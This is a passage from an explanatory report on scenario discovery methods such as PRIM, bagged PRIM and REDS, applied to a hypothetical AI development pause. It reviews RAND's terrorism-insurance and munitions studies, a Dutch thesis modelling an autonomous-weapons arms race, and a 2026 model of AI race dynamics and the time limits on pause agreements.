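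Telling a minister that a pause fails when *C* − 6*r* is negative could just repeat the definition of failure, which is that the remaining lead is below the threshold. The rule is informative only because someone could estimate *C* and *r* separately before the pause begins. A combined input that nobody could estimate until the outcome was known would be useless, even though it would score just as well.

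### Making boxes more stable

A box is of limited use if a new sample from the same model would give a quite different one. Arzamasov and Böhm measure this by running a method on two samples and dividing the volume that the two boxes share by the total volume they cover. They call the average of this ratio consistency. If one sample gave the box with *C* below 4 and *r* above 1/3, and another gave the box with *C* below 3 and *r* above 1/2, the smaller box would lie inside the larger. The ratio would then be the smaller volume divided by the larger, which is 56%.

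Kwakkel and Cunningham proposed bagged PRIM in 2016. The method draws a random sample of the runs with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It also picks a random subset of the inputs, runs PRIM on those and stores the resulting boxes. After many repetitions, it discards every box that another box equals or beats on both coverage and density. If each repetition in the pause example used two of the three inputs, about a third of the repetitions would leave out takeoff length and so could not add a pointless 33-month limit on it.

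Bagged PRIM fits PRIM to many resamples of the runs and keeps the best result. Arzamasov (2019) argues in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* that the correct name for this is bumping, an older term. Bagging normally means averaging many models, which makes predictions steadier, and bagged PRIM does no averaging. Later tests by Arzamasov and Böhm suggest that the difference matters in practice. With 400 runs, bagged PRIM restricted an average of 3.5 inputs, compared with 4.3 for ordinary PRIM, and its densest boxes were slightly denser, but its consistency was lower, at 44.9% against 47.3%. It seems to be better for finding simple boxes than stable ones.

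Both versions in that comparison used a peel size chosen by cross-validation. In this procedure, analysts divide the runs into five parts, find boxes using four of them, measure the boxes on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Choosing the peel size this way improved the results more than bagging did. With 400 runs, it raised the consistency of ordinary PRIM from 42.7% to 47.3% and the density of its last box from 81% to 86%. It also reduced the average number of irrelevant inputs that PRIM restricted from 2.8 to 0.3.

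### Getting more from slow simulations

PRIM makes mistakes largely because it estimates failure rates from small slices of data. With 400 runs and a 5% peel, each candidate slice holds 20 runs. If the true failing share in a slice is 20%, the estimate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, far more than the differences between the best cuts in the pause example. More runs would solve the problem, but in some simulations a single run takes hours or days.

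REDS, short for Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios, gets round this with a surrogate, a statistical model that imitates the simulation. It has four steps:

1. Run the simulation a few hundred times.
2. Train a surrogate on the results, such as a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged).
3. Draw many new combinations of inputs, typically 100,000, and let the surrogate label each as a failure or a success.
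4. Run PRIM on the new cases.

The slices now contain thousands of cases, so chance hardly affects the comparison between them, but the surrogate's errors remain. For a slice with *n* real runs and a true failing share μ, the mean squared error of PRIM's direct estimate is μ(1 − μ)/*n*. REDS improves on PRIM when the surrogate's mean squared error is below this value for most slices. Arzamasov checked this on an artificial problem with five inputs and 400 runs. In a slice where 8% of cases were of interest, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with the real runs alone and 1.4 with the surrogate.

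Arzamasov and Böhm then tested REDS on 32 mathematical functions and a simulation of an electrical grid, using boosted trees as the surrogate. They repeated each experiment 50 times and scored the boxes on 20,000 fresh cases. The table gives averages across all 33 test problems for the densest box that each method returned.

| | PRIM, 400 runs | PRIM, 800 runs | REDS, 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
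| Density | 85.9% | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| Consistency | 47.3% | 49.0% | 53.6% |
| Restricted inputs | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

REDS did better with 400 runs than PRIM with a tuned peel size did with 800. Overall, REDS needed 50% to 75% fewer runs for the same quality, depending on the measure. The gains were larger for functions with more inputs. On one function with 20 inputs, REDS raised density from 74% to 89% with 800 runs. It raised consistency from 17% to only 28%, so two samples would still usually give noticeably different boxes.

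The grid simulation has 12 inputs and models a producer and four consumers who respond to electricity prices. Arzamasov tested samples of 200 to 2,000 runs, and REDS gave denser boxes than PRIM at every sample size. Its boxes were also more consistent than PRIM's above 800 runs. They were less consistent in small samples, partly because smaller boxes overlap less. In one test, a surrogate trained on 400 real runs labelled 200 new cases, and PRIM found a better scenario from those cases than from the 400 runs. The surrogate labelled each case with a probability of failure, which carries more information than a yes or a no.

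REDS saves time when a single simulation takes more than about two seconds. The pause model is far faster, so running more simulations is a better option for its users than using a surrogate. If none of the original runs falls in a small region where the policy fails, a surrogate also has no data from which to predict failure there.

### Degrees and kinds of failure

Analysts who want to know how badly a pause fails can use the remaining lead itself as the output. They can then use PRIM to search for boxes with the lowest average lead, or the regression version of CART to divide the runs into groups with similar leads.

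Logistic regression expresses degrees in another way, as a probability of failure that changes smoothly with the inputs:

Pr(failure) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*r* + *b*₃*T*.

A fitting procedure chooses the coefficients *b* that make the observed results most likely. Lines of equal probability can be slanted, so the method can follow the boundary that PRIM misses, and a minister could see where the risk passes 10% or 50%. But the inputs' contributions are added together, so a long takeoff would partly offset a close follower in the estimated risk. In the pause model, a pause fails whenever the follower overtakes, however long the takeoff lasts. Fitting separate regressions for the two kinds of failure avoids this problem. Because the pause model has no chance events, a straight line separates the overtaking runs perfectly from the rest. The best-fitting coefficients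 therefore grow without limit, and analysts have to penalise large values to get an answer.

Boosted trees can represent "either the follower overtakes or the takeoff is too short" without any such help. The algorithm fits a small tree, fits another to the remaining errors, repeats this for perhaps hundreds of rounds, and adds up the results. The sum of that many trees can't be read as a scenario, so boosted trees are most useful as a surrogate whose predictions PRIM turns into boxes.

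Analysts can give each run one of several labels to distinguish different kinds of failure. In the pause example, the four labels would be success, overtaken, too little safety work, and both failures together. CART can use these labels directly because Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared class shares, works for any number of classes. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen built a version of PRIM that also uses Gini impurity and compared it with CART and with separate PRIM searches for each class. They used 286 runs of a world economy model, sorted into five types of future and a remainder.

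The separate searches gave a short description of all five types, though one description captured only 13 of 28 cases. Gini PRIM found no explanation for one type and no clear explanation for two others. CART divided all the runs in a single pass, but it needed 15 boxes, and most of the purer ones held few runs. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen recommend using all three methods and combining their findings. For a policy that can fail in only two or three ways, separate PRIM searches would probably be enough.

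Labels based on the final result can hide how a run got there. Two pauses might both end with a two-month lead, one after a steady decline and the other after four months of little change and a sudden collapse when the follower's AI began to automate engineering. The steady decline leaves time to react. To separate such cases, analysts can record the lead month by month, calculate how much each pair of trajectories differs, and group similar ones. They can then use PRIM or CART to look for the inputs that produce each group. According to Auping, scenario discovery had used only the final values of runs until a copper market study in his dissertation applied it to whole trajectories. He found that trajectories from nonlinear models are often hard to classify, and hoped that newer clustering techniques would help. The groups depend on how analysts measure difference and how many groups they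 choose, so they should check that a reasonable alternative gives similar results.

### Choosing a method for three inputs or sixty

PRIM and CART are enough for a model whose only inputs are catch-up time, takeoff length and rival effort. A sample of 1,800 runs scores 12 on the rule of thumb for how densely a sample covers the inputs, far above the recommended minimum of 1.5 to 3. Analysts can see the slanted boundary by plotting every pair of inputs. They should search separately for each kind of failure and try a combined input such as *C* − 6*r*. If PRIM and CART disagree about which inputs matter, the plots will usually show why. Rotation and surrogates would add complexity for little gain.

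With sixty inputs, the same 1,800 runs give a score of 1.13, and a score of 1.5 would take about 37 billion runs. No algorithm can make up for that gap unless most of the inputs hardly matter, so the first job is to find out which ones matter. Varying one input at a time from a central case is a poor way to do this. If the central case had a catch-up time of eight months, changing the follower's effort would never alter the result of a six-month pause, and analysts would discard an input that is decisive when the follower is closer. Auping therefore calls for screening methods that account for interactions between inputs.

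REDS with boosted trees is the best-supported choice for the inputs that remain after screening, particularly if the simulation is slow. Analysts should tune the peel size and score the boxes on runs not used to find them, because Arzamasov and Böhm show that scoring on the original runs makes the results look better than they are and can rank the methods in the wrong order. They should then repeat the whole procedure on a new sample. If the same few inputs keep appearing but their limits change, analysts should tell a minister which inputs matter and only roughly at what values the policy starts to fail.

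## What happened when the method was applied to security policy?

Scenario discovery seems to have had few uses in security policy. Davis (2012) reviewed two decades of RAND's work on uncertainty for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, but took its example of scenario discovery from water management. In the water study, two regions defined by three inputs contained 75% of the futures in which the existing water plan did poorly. Defence analysts in the same review mostly found their hard cases by judgement. For a study of rapid long-range conventional strikes, they used imagination, war games and history to choose three kinds of test case: those that demanded a fast response, those with moving targets, and those with targets deep underground.

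RAND teams that included Robert Lempert applied this style of analysis to terrorism insurance and weapons stocks. The closest precedent for AI competition is a Dutch model of two countries racing to build autonomous weapons. It has a leader, a follower and a technology driven by AI, but PRIM worked least well in this case.

### Terrorism insurance and weapons stocks

The market for terrorism insurance shrank after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares the cost of very large losses. The act was due to expire at the end of 2007. *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) compared three options: keep the programme, let it lapse, or keep it and also make insurers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear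 attacks.

For conventional attacks, the existing programme did better than no programme on the outcomes the team examined. It did little about other kinds of attack. Requiring insurers to cover those too, with no other change, brought little benefit and could damage the market for cover against conventional attacks.

According to Claims Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007), the final results showed that the programme usually saved taxpayers money if a conventional attack caused less than $40 billion in property and workers' compensation losses. The 2001 attacks caused less than that. With the programme, more victims have insurance, so the government pays less compensation to the uninsured. If failure means costing taxpayers more than having no programme would, the programme fails in conventional attacks mostly when losses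 exceed $40 billion.

RAND then considered how likely such an attack was, leaving probabilities until last, as in the break-even calculation for the pause. If very large attacks are much rarer than smaller ones, as RAND assumed, the programme reduced the average annual cost to taxpayers.

The resulting advice was to keep the programme for conventional attacks and treat other attacks as a separate problem. RAND's *The Federal Role in Terrorism Insurance* identifies specific reforms for that problem. Congress extended the programme in 2007, as RAND later noted, but that doesn't show that the study changed any votes. Congress could not learn the size of the next attack before it voted. A government considering a pause is in a better position because it can at least try to find out how far behind the follower is.

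Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, asked which mix of air-launched munitions the United States should hold, a policy that has to work repeatedly. They embedded a fast model that assigns weapons to targets in a program that generates military campaigns, and ran it over many thousands of possible twenty-year series of campaigns. They then tested alternative mixes against these futures.

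How well a mix performed depended partly on the rule for replacing weapons after each campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that a force holds 600 long-range and 400 short-range missiles and uses 500 of the long-range ones in the first campaign. Restoring the original stock would give it 600 long-range missiles for the next campaign, while buying 250 of each type would give it 350. Testing the mix against a single campaign would show no difference between the two rules.

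Lempert and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, so it shows that the method can handle a defence problem of this kind but provides little evidence about whether planners would use it. The work also suggests improving the simple pause model, which fixes the length of the pause in advance, by including a rule for what the leader does next, such as ending the pause early or pausing again. That rule may matter as much as the length.

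### A model race for autonomous weapons

In *Modelling a Race for Autonomy*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Wilmes (2023) studied two fictitious countries building autonomous weapons such as drones. Wilmes did the work at TNO, a Dutch research institute that advises on defence. Wilmes and van Waas (2024) then published a short version for NATO members, *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, in a NATO review.

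One country is a hegemon that starts with a bigger economy, larger forces and better technology. The other is a rising nation whose smaller economy grows faster. Wilmes interprets the hegemon as the Western side and judges the results from its point of view.

The model uses system dynamics, a technique that represents a system as stocks that fill and drain over time, with feedback and delays between them. Each country goes through the same cycle:

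1. It estimates how many autonomous systems the other has, after a delay and with an error of up to 25% in either direction.
2. It decides how large a margin of superiority it wants, given the quality of the other's systems and the size of its other forces.
3. It compares the number of systems it wants with the number it has, and orders the difference.
4. If its budget is too small, it spends a larger share of GDP on defence.
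5. The new systems arrive after further delays, and the other country sees them and responds.

The time a country takes to respond has a large effect on the result. A stripped-down version of the loop, much simpler than the thesis's own equations, makes this visible. Suppose two identical countries each want *m* times as many systems as the other and close the gap over τ years. Both stocks then grow at a yearly rate of

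(*m* − 1)/τ.

If each country wants 10% more than the other and takes two years to adjust, the stocks grow by 5% a year, or 28% over five years. If each wants the same margin but takes 0.7 years to adjust, the stocks grow by 14% a year and roughly double in five years.

Wilmes counts a run as an arms race if either country's defence spending as a share of GDP rises by more than 50% within five years. If spending rises in line with the stocks and GDP is constant, only the fast pair in this example is in an arms race.

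The full model has 66 distinct uncertain inputs. Some of the ranges are:

| Input | Hegemon | Rising nation |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at the start | $2–20 trillion | $0.8–2 trillion |
| GDP growth per year | 1–7% | 5–10% |
| Autonomous systems at the start | 1,000–5,000 | 100–1,500 |
| Share of military budget spent on them | 0.1–90% | 0.1–90% |
| Operators per autonomous system | 0.5–10 | 0.01–2 |
| Time to change the desired margin | 0.7–2 years | 0.7–2 years |

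The model uses the number of operators to represent ethical standards, assuming that a stricter country keeps more people in control of its weapons. The hegemon therefore needs about five times as many operators per system on average, a ratio the modeller chose. The thesis's finding that human control can make the hegemon lose the race follows partly from this assumption.

Wilmes used Latin hypercube sampling to make 5,000 runs with no policy, each covering 30 years, and 1,000 runs for each policy. About 40% of the runs without a policy contained an arms race. Both countries raised their spending sharply in 79% of these races, only the hegemon did in 9%, and only the rising nation did in 13%.

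In two thirds of the races, at least one country spent more than 46% of its GDP on defence, a level Wilmes treats as extreme in the thesis. The wide input ranges may be part of the reason. Because these ranges were sampled evenly, half the runs begin with a hegemon that devotes more than 45% of its military budget to autonomous systems. Wilmes argues that the model is meant to find the conditions for a race and that the spending figures should not be read as forecasts. That is a fair defence of the individual figures, but most of the races the model is used to explain could still hardly happen.

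### Caps on autonomy and denial of technology

The thesis tests two kinds of policy. In the first, both countries accept a cap on the autonomy of their weapons at level five of a ten-level scale. At that level, a machine proposes an action and carries it out once a human approves. The static version of the cap applies from the first year, the midway version from year 15, and the adapting version as soon as either country passes level five.

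In the second kind of strategy, the hegemon obstructs the rising nation. The funding strategy cuts off the rising nation's money for autonomous systems once that nation has as many of them as the hegemon. The quality strategy cuts off its access to skilled staff and critical components, such as advanced chips, once its systems work as well as the hegemon's. The combined strategy does both. Examples of how a state might obstruct a rival range from export controls and better job offers to disinformation and the assassination of scientists.

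The hegemon wins a run if its number of autonomous systems multiplied by their average effectiveness is larger than the rival's after 30 years. The last column of this table gives the win rate over all runs, calculated from the thesis's other figures.

| Policy | Runs with a race | Hegemon wins, if there is a race | Hegemon wins, if there is none | Hegemon wins, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 50% | 40% |
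| Static cap | 24% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Midway cap | 30% | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Adapting cap | 32% | 10% | 48% | 36% |
| Quality denial | 35% | 18% | 54% | 41% |
| Funding denial | 14% | 54% | 68% | 66% |
| Combined denial | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |

Combined denial looks best by a wide margin. It cuts the share of runs with a race from 40% to 10% and more than doubles the hegemon's chance of winning. When the rising nation can use the same strategy in return, races disappear and the hegemon wins 97% of runs.

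Much of this result comes from the model's definitions. The model defines an arms race as a steep rise in defence spending, and the funding strategy stops the rival from spending. In the model, denial also always works, costs nothing, and provokes no anger beyond the retaliation that the modeller switches on, although Wilmes acknowledges that a failed or exposed attempt could make tensions much worse. The table therefore shows what denial would achieve if it succeeded perfectly, which is not enough to justify trying it.

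In the runs, combined denial has one side effect that a planner might not guess. The rising nation alone drives 46% of the remaining races. Its systems are less autonomous than it wants, so it has to recruit and train more people to operate them, and its spending jumps. In one run, the hegemon cut off its rival's funding four times. Each cut reduced the rival's stock, the hegemon then relaxed, and the rival started building again.

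In the thesis's conclusions, Wilmes argues that caps make the hegemon lose more often, because countries that can no longer compete on quality will compete on numbers instead. According to the text, the hegemon wins only a third of the time under a cap, but the table gives 40% under the static and midway caps, the same as with no policy.

The difference appears to come from an averaging error. The text gives win rates of 33% for the midway cap, 36% for quality denial, 61% for funding denial and 86% for combined denial. Each matches the simple average of the hegemon's win rates with and without a race, which would be correct if half of all runs contained a race. Under the midway cap only 30% of runs do, so the win rate without a race should get more than twice the weight of the win rate with one.

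The correction changes the advice. A static cap prevents two fifths of the races without changing the hegemon's overall chance of winning. The hegemon wins a smaller share of the races that still occur, but because there are fewer of them, it loses an arms race in 22% of runs, compared with 30% with no policy. Even the adapting cap, the weakest of the three, reduces losses slightly, to 29% of runs.

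The text and the table disagree on other points too:

- One passage explains why the static and adapting caps lead to more races than no policy. The table, and another passage a page earlier, show fewer.
- The text credits quality denial with 30% fewer races. In the table, races fall from 40% to 35% of runs, a reduction of about 13%.

The NATO article repeats some of these problems. It merges the three caps into one row, with races in 29% of runs, which hides the advantage of starting early. It reports that the hegemon wins 26% of races without a policy, compared with 24% in the thesis. The higher figure matches an unweighted average over the three types of race, although one type makes up 79% of races. According to the abstract, most runs end in a race, but the results section gives 40%.

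Wilmes and van Waas recommend in their conclusion that the hegemon combine regulation with obstruction, a mixture that appears in neither publication's tables. They may mean combined denial, since their next sentence describes hindering the rival in both quantity and quality. A defence ministry that followed the literal wording would be adopting an untested policy.

The advantage of starting early is relevant to AI because governments often prefer to wait for a dangerous capability before restricting it. The adapting cap works that way and prevents only half as many races as the static one. Weapons already in development keep arriving after the cap takes effect. In one run, the adapting cap began in year 24, when AI could already support level seven. With 1,000 runs for each cap, the gap between 24% and 32% is too large to be chance, but it depends on the model's assumed delays and on both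 sides keeping their word.

Wilmes also concludes that the hegemon should stay out of races, because it wins half the runs without a race and only a quarter of those with one. This advice needs more caution. Races tend to occur when the rising nation develops AI quickly and needs few people to run its systems, and both would help it win even without a race. To find out whether staying out helps, analysts would have to rerun the same futures with a hegemon that doesn't respond. The study is the closest precedent for AI competition, but none of its six policies has the leader hold back alone, since the caps bind both countries and the denial strategies attack the rival.

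The model also has no equivalent of takeoff length. AI improves along an S-shaped curve that the modeller sets outside the model, on the view that civilian demand drives most of the progress. Better AI never speeds up AI research. The other two uncertainties have rough counterparts. Lead persistence resembles the hegemon's head start combined with the speed of its rival's progress. Rival intent is harder to place, because both countries always respond to a perceived gap by arming, and only the speed and size of the response vary.

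### Where PRIM struggled

Wilmes ran PRIM on the 5,000 runs without a policy, using EMA Workbench's default settings. The best box described races with four conditions: both countries change their desired margin quickly, the rising nation's general forces start out small, and that nation somewhat overestimates the hegemon's stock of autonomous systems.

These conditions make sense, and the reaction times fit the arithmetic of the simple loop. But the box leaves out most of the races. An appendix reports a density of 85% and a coverage of less than 20%, while the main text reports a coverage of about 25%. At 20% coverage, the box holds about 400 of the roughly 2,000 races in the sample, along with 70 runs that had no race. By comparison, the two regions in the water study captured 75% of the failures, and a single box in the pause example captured half.

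In the appendix, PRIM starts from a box in which 30% of the runs are races, though the share in the full sample is 40%. The search may have used a different definition of a race or a different set of runs, so the appendix's other figures deserve some caution.

Narrower searches did not do much better. When Wilmes looked only for races in which both countries armed, PRIM produced almost the same box. For races driven by one country, density never went above 30%, which Wilmes compares to guessing. That comparison may be too harsh, because races driven by the hegemon alone make up less than 4% of all runs, and races driven by the rising nation alone about 5%. If PRIM was searching the whole sample, such races would be at least about six times as common in a box with a density of 30% as in the sample overall. That box would be a poor basis for prediction but could still be useful as a warning.

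The last search mattered most for the advice. Wilmes had chosen combined denial as the best policy and wanted to know when it would still fail. PRIM produced no clear result, so Wilmes used a simpler method, comparing each input's average in runs with a race to its average in runs without one to see which inputs differed most.

In this comparison, combined denial tends to fail when the hegemon reacts quickly, has a fast-growing economy and starts with many autonomous systems, and the rising nation starts with few, develops new ones quickly and needs few people to run them. Wilmes therefore suggests that a third party such as the United Nations could help by easing tensions, so that the hegemon reacts more slowly, and by encouraging the rising nation to keep more humans in control.

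Averages can show which inputs are associated with failure, but they give no threshold. In the pause example, the average catch-up time is 2.0 months in runs where the follower overtakes and 7.3 months in the others. A minister would learn from this that a close follower is dangerous, but not that a six-month pause is safe from any follower more than six months behind, or that the follower's effort matters only when the gap is under six months.

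Averages can also hide the effect of an input that works in opposite directions in different types of race. In races driven by the rising nation alone, the hegemon begins with very high spending on autonomous systems and the rising nation with low spending. In races driven by the hegemon alone, the pattern is reversed. Averaging the two types together partly cancels these differences.

Something like this may have happened with the hegemon's economic growth. According to the thesis's results section, growth is faster than average in runs with a race. According to its discussion section, growth is much slower in the extreme races, which make up two thirds of the total, than in runs without a race. The NATO article's abstract lists a strong hegemon economy among the conditions that prevent races. All three statements could be true if growth has different effects in different kinds of race,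 but they don't give policymakers a usable answer about whether growth makes a race more likely.

Wilmes also grouped the races by how spending changed over time, which is one way to distinguish races that reach similar final results by different paths. Grouping them by the hegemon's spending put 93% of the races in a single group, so it did little to separate them.

### Why the boxes were poor

The thesis does not test why PRIM did badly, so the explanations that follow are inferences from its set-up.

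The most obvious possible cause is the number of inputs. Davis suggests that analysts can usually describe a system at its simplest with perhaps 3 to 12 variables, but this model has 66. By the rule of thumb for sample size, 5,000 runs with 66 inputs score 1.14. The recommended minimum is 1.5, which would take about 420 billion runs.

With that many inputs, PRIM chooses among 132 possible cuts at each step. Each cut removes 5% of the runs in the box, which is 250 runs at first. If an input has no effect, about 40% of the runs in its slice will be races, give or take 3 percentage points. Among 132 such slices, the one with the fewest races will typically be about 8 points below the average by chance. PRIM can therefore cut on an input with no effect instead of one with a real but smaller effect. These chance differences grow as the box shrinks, because a box of 500 runs has slices of only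 25.

Chance is an even bigger problem for the failures of combined denial. Only about 100 of the 1,000 runs under that policy contain a race, so a slice of 50 runs should contain about five. Even if no input had any effect, the chance that at least one of the 132 slices contained no races would be a little under 50%, and PRIM would cut such a slice first. More runs would help, and it would have been easy to make 5,000 for the chosen policy instead of 1,000. But a shortage of failures can't explain the poor box for the runs without a policy, which included about 2,000 races.

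The shape of the failing region probably matters too, because the countries in the model respond to each other and the outcome often depends on a ratio. A rival with 1,000 autonomous systems is a serious threat to a hegemon with 1,200 and a minor one to a hegemon with 5,000. A box that limits each stock separately can't represent this ratio. Davis warns that statistical searches of a detailed model will usually miss such combinations unless analysts add them as variables. Adding *C* − 6*r* made the pause example easy to describe, and here analysts could add the ratio of the two stocks, the ratio of the two economies and the gap in the speed of AI development.

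The label "arms race" may also cover several different processes. Some races are about numbers and others about quality, and some level off while others escalate rapidly. This variety could scatter the races across many inputs in small regions, which PRIM handles poorly. Races driven by one country do have different conditions from the rest, but removing them hardly improved the box. If mixed causes are the problem, the mixture must lie within the races in which both countries arm.

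There may also be no short description for PRIM to find. If twenty inputs each make a race slightly more likely, no algorithm will find a rule about three or four of them that captures most of the races.

The thesis's code is public, so someone could test these explanations by first discarding the runs with impossible levels of spending and screening out the inputs that hardly matter. They would then add the ratios, make several thousand runs for each policy, and search separately for races in numbers and races in quality. A surrogate model, as in REDS, could help with the remaining noise. If coverage rose well above 25% at a similar density, the original set-up was at fault. Otherwise, an estimated probability of a race for each combination of conditions would serve a minister better than a box.

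## Which models of an AI race could supply the runs?

The Dutch arms-race model has no takeoff and no policy under which the leader alone holds back, so it can't supply runs for the pause. A suitable model needs inputs for lead persistence, takeoff length and rival intent. Analysts must also be able to switch on a policy while keeping everything else the same, and to compare an outcome with a failure threshold. The invented pause model meets these conditions, but it takes the catch-up time as given instead of modeling how a follower catches up.

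Several models from 2026 come closer. The most complete is in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan follows two countries month by month through takeoff to study how long a pause agreement between them could last.

### How the leader advances

The leader's compute, *K*, doubles every six months whatever the leader does with it. The leader divides it between customers, capability research (a share *x*) and safety research. Capability, *F*, is 0 when AI automates AI engineering and 1 when it surpasses top human experts, so the time from 0 to 1 is the takeoff length. In the baseline, capability grows at the rate

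d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) √(*xK*).

Here φ(*F*) is the productivity of research assisted by a model of capability *F*, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff. Because of the square root, quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed. If the leader puts half of its compute into capability research, it completes takeoff in 18 months but takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*. The monthly hazard of a catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, is

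λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) d*F*/d*t*] e^−*S*.

The first term in the brackets is the danger of using a model of that capability. The second is the danger of training a stronger one, so it is zero during a pause. A year of safety research at the usual 5% of compute adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. If *H* is the total hazard over the takeoff, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^−*H*.

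At full speed that probability is 75%, which is an input to the model. Gan took this figure and the 18-month takeoff from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the hazard to match.

### Why a six-month lag takes twelve months to close

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. Its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed for the same capability and date. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

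The follower's lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The baseline lag is six months, but the catch-up time is twelve. A simplified example with constant speeds shows why. Suppose the leader is 60 steps ahead and both countries advance ten steps a month, so the lag is six months. The follower gets eight of its ten steps from diffusion and two from its own research.

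If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap narrows. When the gap is down to 30 steps, diffusion supplies only four steps a month, and at the very end the follower gains only the two steps a month from its own research. The first half of the gap therefore takes just under four months to close, and the second half takes more than eight.

In general, if the gap is *G*, diffusion closes a share δ of it each month and the follower's own research moves at speed *a*, the catch-up time is

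(1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*).

In the example δ is 8/60, so this is 7.5 × ln 5, or about 12 months. A follower that relied less on diffusion would catch up sooner. Gan finds that a follower six months behind needs 6.0 months to catch up if it keeps pace through its own research alone, and 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Followers with the same lag can therefore take very different amounts of time to catch up.

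Diffusion also complicates rival intent because it lets a follower gain on the leader without any effort of its own. The invented pause model assumes that a follower making no effort gains nothing. In the 60-step example, a follower that does no research of its own during a six-month pause still learns from the leader, and its catch-up time drops from 12 months to 7.7, compared with 6 at full effort. A follower's promise to stop its own research therefore does little to preserve the lead unless the follower also stops adopting the leader's methods. Compliance with Gan's agreement means doing both.

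A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if it progresses at least as fast as the follower's own research does. In the baseline, this takes only 0.86% of the leader's compute. If the leader uses 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

### Why an agreement to pause has a time limit

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same but their compute keeps growing. A follower that secretly restarts after two years has sixteen times the compute it had at the start of the pause, so its own research runs four times as fast.

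In the 60-step example, the follower's own research would then supply eight steps a month instead of two, and the catch-up time would be 7.5 × ln 2, or 5.2 months. Gan's full model gives a catch-up time of 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two.

This matters because the leader needs time to discover a secret advance and respond. Gan puts invented values on the possible results for each country:

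- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 for a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances

Inspectors find a secret advance at an average rate of *m* per month, and if they find it within the catch-up time *w*, both countries go back to racing. Cheating doesn't pay if

e^−*mw* (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. But monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* can be at most 0.056. Both conditions hold only while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months. It falls below that at month 18.9 of the pause, and voluntary cooperation then ends.

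Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the necessary catch-up time to 3.45 months. Cooperation in a 36-month pause then holds through month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before a secret advance could succeed. If the agreement instead requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and it holds until month 25.5.

These dates depend heavily on the invented values. The game assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if both race, while the simulation gives 2.3% for a 36-month pause and 80% for a race. With the simulated risks, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a secret advance, so its threat to restart isn't credible. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation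 is worth less and lasts only until month 0.1.

### When domestic limits raise global risk

Gan also tests policies that the leader adopts alone while the follower races. The results depend on when the danger ends. In the baseline, the first country to complete takeoff ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by using its AI defensively. In the alternative, each country remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff.

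| Leader's policy | Follower overtakes | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Global risk if both must finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | No | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | No | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | Yes | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute on capability, 25% on safety | No | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly limit on risk | No | 97% | 99% |
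| Older models for AI research | No | 87% | 97% |

The last two policies raise global risk from 80% to 97% and 87% when the follower races, although they cut the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% and 68% if the follower is ignored. Both slow the leader late in the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, and the follower nearly catches up while having less safety knowledge. Under the monthly limit, the leader's contribution to the risk falls from 67 to 49 percentage points, but the follower's rises from 13 to 47.

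This result depends on the baseline assumption about when the danger ends. If the danger instead ends only when both countries finish, the monthly limit is no worse than full speed, and using older models is slightly better.

The table also shows that whether a policy fails depends on the definition of failure. If failure means that the follower overtakes, the monthly limit succeeds and the customer-only pause fails. If failure means that global risk is higher than at full speed, then in the baseline the monthly limit fails and the customer-only pause succeeds.

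### Turning the model into runs

Gan describes the numbers as scenario inputs, not estimates, and mostly varies one or two at a time. Scenario discovery would vary them together. These ten are good candidates, and the alternatives come from Gan's own checks:

| Input | Baseline | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag | 6 months | 4 and 8 months |
| Catch-up time at the start | 12 months | 4.4 to 14.9 months |
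| Takeoff length | 18 months | 36 months |
| Time for compute to double | 6 months | 3 months |
| Catastrophe risk at full speed | 75% | 25% |
| Risk after a 12-month pause | 40% | 10%, with the lower risk at full speed |
| Follower's safety learning | Half the leader's | Equal to the leader's |
| Cost of monitoring | 27 | 13.5 and 54 |
| Delay before the leader can restart | None | 1 and 2 months |
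| When the danger ends | First arrival | Both arrivals |

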